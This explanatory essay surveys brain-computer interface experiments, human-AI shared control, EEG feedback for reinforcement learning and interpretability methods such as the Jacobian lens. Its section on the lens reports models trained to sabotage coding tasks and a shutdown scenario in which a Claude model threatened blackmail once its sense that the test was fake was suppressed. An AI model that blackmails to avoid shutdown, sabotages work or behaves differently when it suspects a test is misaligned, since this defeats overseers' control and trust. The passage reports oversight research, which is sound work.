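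Risk also weighs differently for healthy people, as Bostrom argued. The trials can't easily reveal subtle harm to a healthy mind. Card and colleagues report that their participant kept the top score on a brief test of mental function for eight months, but such tests detect dementia and would miss a slight loss of memory or verbal fluency. A healthy buyer would want to know about losses like these and about rare complications. To show with 95% confidence that a complication affects fewer than one person in a hundred, a trial would need about 300 people in a row without a case, roughly ten times as many as Neuralink had implanted by November 2026.

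## Experiments in which AI works from a person's brain signals

The language model in a speech implant helps turn attempted words into text, but the person decides what to say. In other experiments the AI has a larger role, either carrying out part of an action itself or learning from how a person's brain responds to what it has just done. These experiments come closest to the cooperation that Musk and Altman have in mind. Nearly all are small, and in many the person could have sent the same information by pressing a button.

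### Shared control of a cursor and a robot arm

In shared control, a person's brain signals and an AI program together determine an action. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, describes two main types. Some systems work out the person's goal and then carry out the whole action. Others combine the person's signals with the AI's predictions throughout.

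Lee and colleagues published the best-known recent experiment, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, in Nature Machine Intelligence in September 2025. It had four participants, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down, according to *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), an account by the researchers' engineering school, UCLA Samueli. Each participant wore a cap of scalp electrodes, and a decoder turned their EEG into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. A second AI program used a camera to track those movements and help complete them.

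Eduardo Fernández, who led the 2021 trial of an implant in a blind woman's visual cortex, explained how an AI copilot can help with movement in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Once the copilot knows a person's goal, it can help because the movements that follow are fairly predictable. The hard part is identifying the goal, which it infers from the person's earlier movements and the context.

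A simplified calculation shows how a program can infer a person's intended target from poor signals. Suppose there are eight equally likely targets, and each decoded movement is twice as likely to point at the intended target as at any other. A single movement then points at the right target only two times in nine. But if one target has received three more movements than each of the others, the probability that it is the intended one is 2³/(2³ + 7), or 53%. With a lead of six, the probability is 64/71, or 90%, and the program can steer toward that target and ignore stray movements.

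In the cursor task, participants had to move the cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second. In the other task, they used the robot arm to move four blocks to set positions. All four participants finished both tasks significantly faster with the AI. The paralysed man's cursor performance was almost four times better with it. He moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the AI and could not complete the task without it.

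Fernández cautioned that the study had only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks did not imitate daily life. The lack of a control group matters least of these limitations, because the participants did the tasks both with and without the AI.

The person's essential contribution was choosing the target, which is 3 bits of information when there are eight targets. The AI helped with the steering, which the person could not do well alone. Without a brain signal, the AI would have had to guess the target and would have been right one time in eight.

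A mouse would probably have worked better for all four participants, including the man whose paralysis affected only his lower body. An eye tracker is the fairer comparison for someone who can't use their hands, and it beat the Davis participant's implant on large targets. An AI could infer a person's goal from eye movements much as it does from EEG.

*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly automated systems can outperform direct brain control, yet users preferred more control. The 2025 review adds that badly calibrated help from the AI frustrates people, and that researchers have no standard way to compare these systems. Shared control also makes it harder to say who is responsible for an action.

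### Swapping the brain signal

Researchers can measure what the AI adds by testing a system with and without it, and what the brain signal adds by keeping the AI and swapping the signal. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of test in *NI-ACT*, using recordings from electrodes in monkeys' brains. The recordings came from earlier experiments in which the monkeys reached for targets. The monkeys never saw the robot, which existed only in a simulation.

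Each scene had three coloured cubes in three of seven possible directions. During training, a program demonstrated how to grasp each of the three cubes in every layout, so the robot had only a one-in-three chance of choosing the intended cube from the camera images alone. One neural network read a short stretch of brain activity once, before the robot moved. It passed the result to a second network, which controlled the arm from camera images and revised its plan about every half-second.

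When Li and colleagues substituted a recording from a reach in a different direction, the robot's choice changed accordingly. The new direction often pointed to an empty spot, where the robot was bound to fail, so they reported results separately for scenes where it pointed to another cube. In this experiment, the brain signal determined which object to pick up and the AI worked out how.

They also varied the form of the signal sent to the robot. In 132 new scenes, the robot completed 69% of grasps when it received a simple label for one of the seven directions and 81% when it received a pattern of 128 numbers taken from inside the first network. A further control showed that this gain did not come from details that varied from one reach to the next, so it is not good evidence that the richer signal conveyed more of what the animal intended. The longer pattern seems to have been easier for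 the second network to use. Even a perfect signal about seven directions carries only log₂7 ≈ 2.8 bits, which a keyboard with seven keys could send without decoding errors.

Brain signals might reveal a person's goal sooner than movement does, because premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, holds information about the goal of a reach before the hand moves. In one session, 77% of grasps were completed using signals from premotor cortex, against 53% using signals from primary motor cortex over the same time window. In another task, premotor activity from before the animal's cue to move was enough to direct complete grasps. A device that reads a goal this early could save a fraction of a second on each decision, but it would not let a person make more decisions at once.

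### Correcting a robot by noticing its mistake

Shared control relies on the person trying to do something, but error-related potentials, the brain's responses to noticing a mistake, occur without deliberate effort. In 2017, MIT News reported on a robot that used these responses. It explained that earlier EEG-controlled robots had required people to learn to "think" in a prescribed way.

*Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a person wearing an EEG cap watched a humanoid robot, Baxter, choose between two objects. The researchers decoded error-related potentials, the brain's responses to noticing a mistake, as they occurred and used them to control the robot's choice. The participants were untrained, unscreened members of the general population. When the first response was misclassified and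 the robot went on to make the wrong choice, the person's brain produced another response. Analysis after the experiment showed that using this later response could greatly improve the decoder's accuracy.

The task suited the signal well because, with only two options, "wrong" also means "choose the other one". With eight options, "wrong" rules out only one.

The benefit also depends on how good the robot already is. Suppose the decoder catches 70% of the robot's mistakes and correctly stays quiet after 70% of its good choices, and the robot switches whenever it detects an error. If the robot is right with probability *p*, its accuracy after correction is

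0.7 × *p* + 0.7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.7

whatever the value of *p*. A robot that guesses at random improves from 50% to 70%, but one that was right 90% of the time gets worse. When the decoder reports an error by the better robot, there is still a 79% chance that the robot was right. A sensible program would then ignore the signal, so a noisy error signal becomes less useful as the AI improves. A button would have the same problem if people pressed it just as inaccurately.

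### Error signals as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. It learns slowly when rewards are rare, for example when it finds out only at the end of a game whether it has won. A person's error-related potentials could provide feedback on each move.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a maze with a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The training went as follows:

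1. A person wearing an EEG cap watched 10 or 20 example games, in which the player made a move every 1.5 seconds.
2. A decoder examined an 800-millisecond stretch of EEG for each move and classified the move as an error or not. The researchers had trained the decoder on a simpler game, catching a falling egg, where the right move is obvious.
3. A program estimated Q(*s*, *a*), the value that the person seemed to place on action *a* in situation *s*. It assumed that the person would choose an action with probability exp((Q − V)/α), where V makes the probabilities add up to 1 and α sets how random the choices are. The program adjusted Q until moves without an error response became likely and moves with one became unlikely.
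4. The program turned Q into an extra reward for each move and added it to the game's own reward for winning.
5. The agent then trained without the person. After *e* games the extra reward had a weight of 3 × exp(−*e*/80), which falls from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. This limited the harm from decoding errors.

Using data from five people, Xu and colleagues reported that an agent trained with brain signals learned 2.25 times as fast as one trained without them. Judging every move during training needed about 2,070 judgements per person, or 52 minutes of watching at 1.5 seconds a move. Judging only the example games needed about 506, or 13 minutes.

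They also tested whether people could give the same feedback by pressing keys. Online workers watched a similar maze game and marked each move as right or wrong. At 1.5 seconds a move, the workers correctly marked 74% of right moves and 53% of wrong ones, excluding the trials of people who responded to fewer than half the moves. The EEG decoder got 70% and 73%. At half a second a move, the workers caught only 22% of the wrong moves.

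The comparison favours EEG more than it should, because the key-pressers were anonymous workers at home, while the EEG participants sat in a laboratory with researchers present. EEG was not obviously faster, since the workers took about 0.54 seconds to mark a wrong move and the decoder used 0.8 seconds of signal. The strongest argument for EEG here is that it spares people effort, since the key-pressers found the task less comfortable as it sped up.

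### Newer experiments with brain signals as rewards

In 2025 a group at Korea University moved from games to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and avoid obstacles. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used EEG that other researchers had recorded from 12 people watching a real robot. They replayed these recordings while the simulated arm learned. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used recordings from 12 people in the same way and varied how much the brain signal counted. Their reward for each step was

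total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

where *p* is the decoder's probability that the person saw an error. With α at 0.3 and *p* at 0.9, the arm loses 0.12.

The experiments replayed old EEG recordings from 12 people who never saw the simulated arm, so their brains could not have been reacting to its mistakes. The recordings can carry information about a simulated move only if software matches each move to a suitable recording, which means the software has already judged the move. The experiments therefore test whether an arm can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but not whether a person watching it would give useful feedback.

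Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used near-infrared recordings of blood oxygen in the brain. Their 21 participants had watched or remotely operated the same kind of simulated robot that the AI agent later learned to control, so the brain data matched the robot's actions. The signal helped when it adjusted the agent's estimates of how good each action was, but adding it to the reward made little or no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers corrupted the decoder's output, which suggests that the signal produced them.

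But the decoder had learned to predict whether the robot's action was close to the best one, as judged by a well-trained program. Nobody asked the participants what they thought. The computer therefore already had the answers that the decoder was estimating from brain signals. Santaniello and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and say that future work should compare the method with other kinds of human feedback.

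*Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025) compared a brain signal with a rating scale in the same people. Participants moved objects in virtual reality while a program tried to find which of four combinations of colour change, sound and vibration felt most realistic. The program learned from their slider ratings in one condition and from their decoded EEG in the other. It behaved unstably in both, probably because it had too few trials to learn from. The decoder was trained on each person's own slider ratings from 140 earlier trials, so it could spare people the interruption of rating each trial, but it was unlikely to reflect their preferences more accurately than the ratings did.

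| Experiment | People's brain data | Without the brain signal | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, maze | EEG of 5 people | Slower learning | 2.25 times as fast |
| Kim and colleagues, July 2025, simulated arm | Replayed EEG of 12 | 0% success late in training | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues, November 2025, simulated arm | Replayed EEG of 12 | 22% success | 37% with α at 0.3, 14% at 0.5 |
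| Santaniello and colleagues, simulated arm | Blood oxygen of 21 | Slower learning | Faster, depending on how the program used it |
| *Neuroadaptive haptics*, virtual touch | EEG of 8 in this comparison | Unstable with slider ratings | Unstable |

In the July experiment, an arm that learned from a detailed reward written by engineers succeeded 54% of the time, more than the arm with the brain signal. In the November experiment, the gap between 22% and 37% was smaller than the spread between runs within either condition. That experiment also trained the arm for longer, and the arm without brain signals then succeeded some of the time. With α at 0.5, the arm became overcautious, colliding least but also completing the task least often.

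These experiments also test a hope behind the alignment-aid proposals that a BCI could give an AI more detailed feedback than a yes or no. The 2026 near-infrared study scored its decoders with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Decoders that sorted the robot's actions into two classes scored 0.67 to 0.72, and those with three classes scored only 0.47 to 0.50. Adding a class makes any classification harder, but the agents with three-class decoders also learned less well overall. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2026) found that adjusting a decoder with a small amount of a person's own data raised the average score by 17% for two classes and 41% for more than two. Detailed feedback from brain signals may therefore be possible, but for now a rating from 1 to 10 gives far more detail.

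### Language and speech models tuned on brain recordings

Brain recordings can also shape a model more directly. In 2019 Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe further trained BERT, a language model, to predict people's brain activity as they read. It became better at this, including for people whose recordings it had not trained on. Its performance on ordinary language tasks did not get worse, but it did not clearly improve either.

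Moussa, Klakow and Toneva got a stronger result with speech models in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning* (2025). They trained the models on brain scans of people listening to stories. They gave the model a piece of the audio, used an added layer to predict the blood-flow response at many points in the listener's brain, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the prediction error. After this "brain-tuning", the models matched new recordings from the brain's language areas better, relied less on simple features of the sound, and did better on other tasks that depend on meaning.

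The researchers compared the models tuned on real brain data with models tuned on scrambled brain data and with models given extra training on the same audio, so the improvement wasn't just the result of more training. The result modestly supports Long's suggestion that brain data could help models process information in a more human-like way. The gain may partly reflect a weakness of speech models, which learn from sound and pick up less about meaning than models trained on text. Text is much cheaper than scanner time, so it matters in practice whether brain data adds anything that more text would not.

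A model that better predicts brain activity isn't necessarily easier to understand. It has as many weights as before, and the listeners learned nothing about how it works.

### Combining several people's brains

Groups often make better decisions than individuals. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. A group can do better still by giving more weight to the people who are more likely to be right. The ideal weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so one person who is right 90% of the time should outweigh two people who disagree with that person and are each right 60% of the time.

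In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* (2019), Valeriani and Poli asked participants to look for a particular face in pictures of crowds. A decoder used each participant's EEG to estimate how confident they were in each answer, and this estimate determined the weight of their vote in the group's decision. An image-recognition network did the same task and also had a weighted vote. The mixed groups were up to 35% more accurate than the network, the average participant or an unaided human group of the same size.

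Part of that gain comes from voting, which needs no electrodes. The EEG adds an estimate of confidence, but people can usually rate their own confidence. A computer can also estimate it from response times, since quick answers tend to be more confident. The brain signal is most useful when decisions come too fast for ratings or when people misjudge their own confidence.

BrainNet, an experiment that Linxing Preston Jiang, Andrea Stocco and colleagues published in 2019, linked the brains of three people playing a game similar to Tetris. Two senders could see whether the falling block had to rotate to fit, but the receiver, who controlled the block, could not. Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two flickering lights, and a computer read the answer from their EEG. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head then produced a flash of light in their vision for yes and nothing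 for no. The receiver also chose by looking at a light, and the senders had one more chance to correct the choice.

In BrainNet, five groups of three averaged 81% correct, where guessing would give 50%, which showed that people can use information delivered by a pulse to the brain. When the researchers added errors to one sender's messages, receivers learned from the flashes alone which sender to trust. But if errors were equally common in both directions, 81% accuracy corresponds to only about 0.3 bits per decision, far less than the senders could have conveyed by saying "rotate" aloud.

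### When people and AI beat the better of the two

Most of these experiments compare the combined system with the person alone or the AI alone, depending on which one the brain signal was meant to help. A harder test is whether the combination beats the better of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone applied this test in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on tasks such as diagnosing illness, spotting deepfakes and forecasting demand. They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

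People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

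The copilot study passes this harder test for the paralysed man's block task, if the AI had no other way to know where he wanted the blocks. He couldn't do the task without the AI, and the AI needed his choice. Combinations like this can keep working even with much more capable AI, because the person will still know what they want. The AI needs only a few bits at a time from the person, and someone who can move or speak can supply those without a BCI.

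The maze experiment is different because anyone who can spot each wrong move in a small maze could also solve it. The person's judgement is useful there for teaching the agent what the person already knows. If the AI is better than the person at the task, its mistakes are harder to notice. An error-related potential occurs only when someone notices a mistake, so a wrong answer that looks right would produce no signal.

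## Experiments on whether more information brings understanding of an opaque system

When an AI's wrong answer looks right, a person has to understand something about how the AI reached it to notice the mistake. None of the trials and experiments described so far gave anyone a direct link to the inside of a model. The nearest evidence comes from people who studied a model's workings on a screen, and from animals that learned to use artificial signals in their brains.

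### Four tests of understanding

People often feel that they understand a system when they don't, so it is safer to judge by what they can do. Four abilities matter with an opaque model:

- predicting what the model will output for a new input
- spotting errors, so as to know when to disregard the output
- explaining which parts of the input and which steps inside the model led to the output
- intervening, which means changing something inside the model and getting the expected result

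Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A person who uses a speech implant every day may learn which words it tends to get wrong without knowing why. Someone else may give a fluent explanation that is false. Explaining is therefore the hardest ability to score, and the best check on an explanation is whether it leads to correct predictions or successful interventions.

### What a link to the raw activations would deliver

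An activation is the value a unit in a network passes on for a particular input. Weights stay the same across inputs but activations change, so activations are the natural thing to watch when following a model as it works.

Suppose a language model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 activations for every token. At 16 bits per activation, that is 16 million bits per token. A person who took in 10 bits a second would need about 18.5 days to receive the activations for one token. At 10 million bits a second, Bostrom's figure for the retina, it would take 1.6 seconds. Receiving the activations for a 500-token answer would take about 13 minutes at the retina's rate, compared with a minute and a half to read the answer.

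Thirteen minutes might be a reasonable time to spend on understanding an important answer, but the person would have received only numbers. For example, the tiny network from the first section detects whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, the activations of its two units are 2 and 1 and the output is 0. Someone who received those numbers would have a complete record of what happened inside the network for that input, but couldn't tell whether the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 or always outputs 0. To know the reason for an output, a person has to know what would have happened if the input had been different.

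Individual activations in a large model are also hard to interpret, because a concept usually corresponds to a pattern spread over many of them.

This objection isn't decisive, because the retina also sends the brain only spikes, and the brain learns to see with them. Whether it could learn to use a model's activations in the same way depends on how brains learn new signals, which the animal experiments below address.

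### Showing people a model's workings

A much simpler case is a model with few enough weights to fit on a screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added the results.

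The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Some could see the model's weights, and others could not. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

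Seeing the weights of the two-feature model helped people predict its estimates, unsurprisingly, since they only had to remember that it added $350,000 for a bathroom and $1,000 for a square foot. But they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. People who had a model made better estimates than people who didn't, but on ordinary apartments they would have done better still by copying the model.

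To test whether people could spot the model's errors, the researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't adjust for this odd layout, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The result was less clear for an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, perhaps because that layout wasn't odd enough.

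Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights caught its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no message, but the difference essentially disappeared when there was one.

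The clear eight-feature model took very little bandwidth to convey, since it had only eight weights and a constant. In the first two experiments, the people who saw these nine numbers did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. A faster link would only have delivered the numbers slightly sooner, and one sentence telling people where to look helped more.

In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also noticed that participants who had been using the clear two-feature model made first guesses close to its predictions for apartments whose predictions they hadn't yet seen. The researchers suspect that the participants had absorbed the model's weights and were applying them. This matters for proposals to merge people with AI, because someone who has learned to think like a model may predict it well for that reason but makes a poor independent check on it.

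The participants were laypeople working quickly on one simple model, and specialists might do better. Seeing the weights did help the researchers, who could tell from them that the model would make a mistake on an apartment with too many bathrooms. The study gives good reason to doubt that access to a model's workings automatically helps, especially when someone has to decide fast, but it doesn't show that access is useless.

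### Hours of work for a few dozen words

Large language models take far more effort to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrived at particular answers. They aimed to find circuits, which are groups of connected parts inside the model that together carry out a step of the computation.

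Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that understanding the circuits found in this line of work took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The method also captured only a fraction of the model's total computation, and some of what it showed might have come from the tools instead of the model.

If a researcher takes three hours to work through a 30-word prompt, they cover 10 words an hour, while an ordinary reader covers 15,000. At that rate, if an AI reasoned for 100,000 words before acting, studying its reasoning would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. This estimate is crude because it assumes that effort grows in proportion to the length of the text.

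Anthropic didn't break down the hours by task. Some of the time may go to navigating a large diagram, which a better interface could reduce. But the company thought that understanding longer reasoning would require a better method and better ways to make sense of the results, perhaps with help from AI. Neither improvement depends much on how fast the diagram reaches the researcher. AI could save a great deal of time, but the researcher would then rely on a second model's account of the first.

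### Translating activations into words

In 2026 Anthropic researchers published a way to have a computer do part of the translation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For any point in a model's computation, it lists the words that the activations there tend to make the model say, at that moment or later. It works roughly as follows:

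1. The researchers take the activations *h* at one layer and measure how a small change in each of them would alter the activations at the model's last layer, for the current token and later ones. The table of these effects is a matrix called a Jacobian.
2. They average this matrix over 1,000 prompts. Averaging removes effects that belong to one particular text and leaves the model's general tendencies. The result is one matrix *J* for each layer.
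3. They multiply *h* by *J* and pass the result through the model's own final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
4. They sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

As a formula, this is

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*))

where norm rescales the numbers, *W* is the model's table for turning its last activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

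A toy example shows why nobody could read the activations directly. Suppose a layer had just two activations, with values 1 and 2, and the patterns for "spider", "ant" and "table" were (1, 2), (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1). Leaving out the rescaling, the score for "spider" is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the scores for "ant" and "table" are 3.5 and −0.5. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 81%, 18% and 0.3%. Both activations contribute to all three scores, so neither one represents only "spider".

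The researchers tested the lens by changing the patterns it detected inside a Claude model. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared on the lens's list partway through the computation, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern changed the answer from 8 to 6. A single replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. So, at least in these cases, the words on the list take part in the computation and aren't just a by-product of it.

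Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the patterns the lens picks out hold a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these patterns while the model was working on a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. Asked only to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the patterns altogether, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it almost entirely lost the ability to reason in several steps. This is encouraging for oversight, because an overseer probably most wants to follow that kind of reasoning.

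The lens also reduces the amount of data. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so 30 concepts need about 500 bits, compared with 16 million for the raw activations in the earlier example. But a model that writes 100 tokens a second, with 30 concepts for each, would still produce 50,000 bits a second, which is more than anyone could read. A faster link might help here if people could take in words through an implant faster than through their eyes.

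But a program can do most of this reading. Gurnee and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to misbehave on coding tasks. For 40 ordinary coding prompts, they counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared among the lens's top ten as the model began to respond. The words appeared often in the misbehaving models and hardly at all in an unmodified one. A person would then only have to look at the cases the count picked out.

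They would still have to work out what the words meant. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model didn't attempt blackmail. The lens's list included "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers took as a sign that the model was treating the scenario as staged. They checked this by switching off the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, and the model then threatened blackmail some of the time. A faster link would not have replaced that experiment, because "fake" was a sign of a suspected test in this model and of deliberate sabotage in another, and a reader who saw only the word could easily have confused the two.

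The method has other limits. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to phrases, and its lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on a different model. These experiments show that the lists track the model's computation, but not whether people who have the lists catch more of the model's mistakes. The apartment study is a reason not to assume that they would.

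The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the brain. In this theory, many specialised parts of the brain work in parallel and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that the other parts can read. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on the work written for Anthropic by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, notes several close similarities between the patterns and the human workspace. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory. If it is right, it counts against the idea that bandwidth limits understanding, because an implant could feed the specialised parts of the brain very quickly, but the person would still reason about the result through a channel that holds little at a time.

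### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The clearest attempt to teach people what an opaque model had learned used chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from slightly worse ones.

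They then discarded most of the concepts they found, keeping only those that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. A concept counted as new if the patterns in AlphaZero's own games captured it better than the patterns in human games did. They picked chess positions to illustrate each remaining concept.

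Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. These percentages are consistent with tests of 12 positions for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those were the test sizes, the fourth player got only one more position right, and the group's total rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24.

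In the PNAS version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept. No comparison group took both tests without studying the solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The players may also have picked up a rough habit, such as looking harder at moves that seem strange, that raised their scores without teaching them any particular concept. Because the researchers kept only concepts that a network could learn from examples, the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn.

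Even so, the study is better evidence than a feeling of insight would be, because the players had to predict a stronger system's choices in positions they hadn't seen. It also required very little data. A chess position takes at most about 150 bits to specify, and a line of ten moves perhaps 50 more, so a dozen worked examples come to about 2,400 bits. At 10 bits a second, a person could receive all of it in four minutes, so the grandmasters spent any time beyond that thinking.

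The teaching was possible because the researchers selected those 2,400 bits from everything they could have shown, and because the players had decades of chess experience. Chess is also unusually easy to teach this way, since a stronger program can check whether a move is good. There is no equally reliable way to check much of the advice that a language model gives.

### Whether a brain could learn a model's signals

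Advocates of a direct link could reply that all these methods rely on conscious, verbal learning, and that brains also learn without it. The usual example is sensory substitution, in which a device delivers information from one sense through another. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues sat blind volunteers in a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back, which reproduced the picture from a television camera on their skin. With practice the volunteers learned to recognise objects, and being able to move the camera themselves mattered a great deal.

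Animals can also learn artificial signals sent directly to the brain. Hu and colleagues describe owl monkeys that learned to tell apart four patterns of pulses delivered to the touch cortex and used them to choose which of two doors had food behind it. Other monkeys learned to distinguish three identical-looking targets by the pattern of stimulation that came with each. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* adds that animals can detect as little as a single pulse and stay sensitive to stimulation for years.

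Stimulation can work as an instruction too. *Injecting Instructions into Premotor Cortex* (Lebedev and Ossadtchi, 2018) discusses an experiment by Mazurek and Schieber in which monkeys learned to use the location of stimulation in their premotor cortex to tell which of four handles to grasp. The monkeys chose correctly 96 to 99% of the time. By the Wolpaw formula, each instruction carried 1.7 to 1.9 bits.

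An experiment published in 2015 by Dadarlat, O'Doherty and Sabes comes closest to what a link to a model would need, because the signal was continuous and didn't resemble natural touch. Stimulation through eight electrodes in each monkey's touch cortex indicated the direction and distance from its hand to a target it couldn't see. At first the monkeys also saw a field of moving dots that gave the same information. Once they had learned how the stimulation corresponded to the dots, they could reach the target using the stimulation alone.

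They also combined the two signals, giving more weight to whichever was more reliable at the time. The most accurate way to do this is to weight each signal by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If the dots locate the target to within 2 centimetres and the stimulation to within 4, the dots should get 80% of the weight. The combined estimate is then accurate to about 1.8 centimetres, slightly better than the dots alone. The review *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* cites early results from this work as agreeing with how people and animals combine their natural senses.

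So a brain can learn to use a code that it did not evolve to read. A person might in principle do the same with signals from inside an AI model, and come to sense when the model was about to go wrong. But the learning in these experiments required a second source of information. Bach-y-Rita's volunteers already knew the objects by touch, and the monkeys learned what the stimulation meant from the moving dots. Nobody has such a source for an opaque model. If interpretability researchers worked out what the activations meant, their findings could provide one, but the person could then simply read the findings.

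Brains also pick up only some signals. Hu and colleagues mention a control experiment in which stimulating the posterior parietal cortex, which is further back in the brain than the touch cortex, didn't produce a usable cue. In *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback*, Abbasi, Lassagne and colleagues (2023) trained mice to move a virtual cursor with neurons in the motor cortex, and gave them feedback by activating neurons in the touch cortex with patterns of light. The mice learned the task only when the pattern moved smoothly across the cortex.

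This would be a serious obstacle for raw activations, which have no natural layout. Shuffling the units in a layer, along with their weights, would not change the model's outputs. To turn activations into a smooth pattern on the cortex, someone would first have to find out which ones belong together, and that is already a large part of interpretability research.

Sadtler and colleagues found a related limit in 2014, in monkeys that moved a cursor by brain activity alone. Neurons don't vary independently, and the activity of the dozens of neurons recorded mostly stayed within a limited set of joint patterns. The researchers then changed the decoder so that the same activity moved the cursor differently. The monkeys adapted within hours when they could control the new decoder with the old patterns, but learned much less when it required patterns outside the usual set.

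For example, suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, and more firing moves the cursor right. If the researchers reverse the decoder, the animal can succeed by firing both neurons less, which it already knows how to do. If they make the cursor respond only to the difference between the two neurons, it won't move until the animal learns to fire one without the other. Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could learn such decoders after several days of gradual training, so the limit slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

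Sadtler and colleagues studied signals leaving the motor cortex, so their result applies to incoming information only by analogy. It suggests that a brain learns a new connection fastest when the connection fits patterns the brain already has. If so, the concepts that people most need help to understand, the ones unlike any human idea, would be the slowest to learn through an implant, as they are through a screen.

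Suppose the learning worked anyway, and a person linked to a model came to feel uneasy whenever it was about to give a wrong answer. They would pass the tests of predicting and spotting errors but might fail the test of explaining them, like a mechanic who hears that an engine is failing but can't say which part. That would still be useful. To learn this, though, the person would need many answers known to be right or wrong. At one a minute for eight hours, they would get 480 a day, while a program could train on millions. The program could then alert people with a warning light, which conveys only one bit of information.

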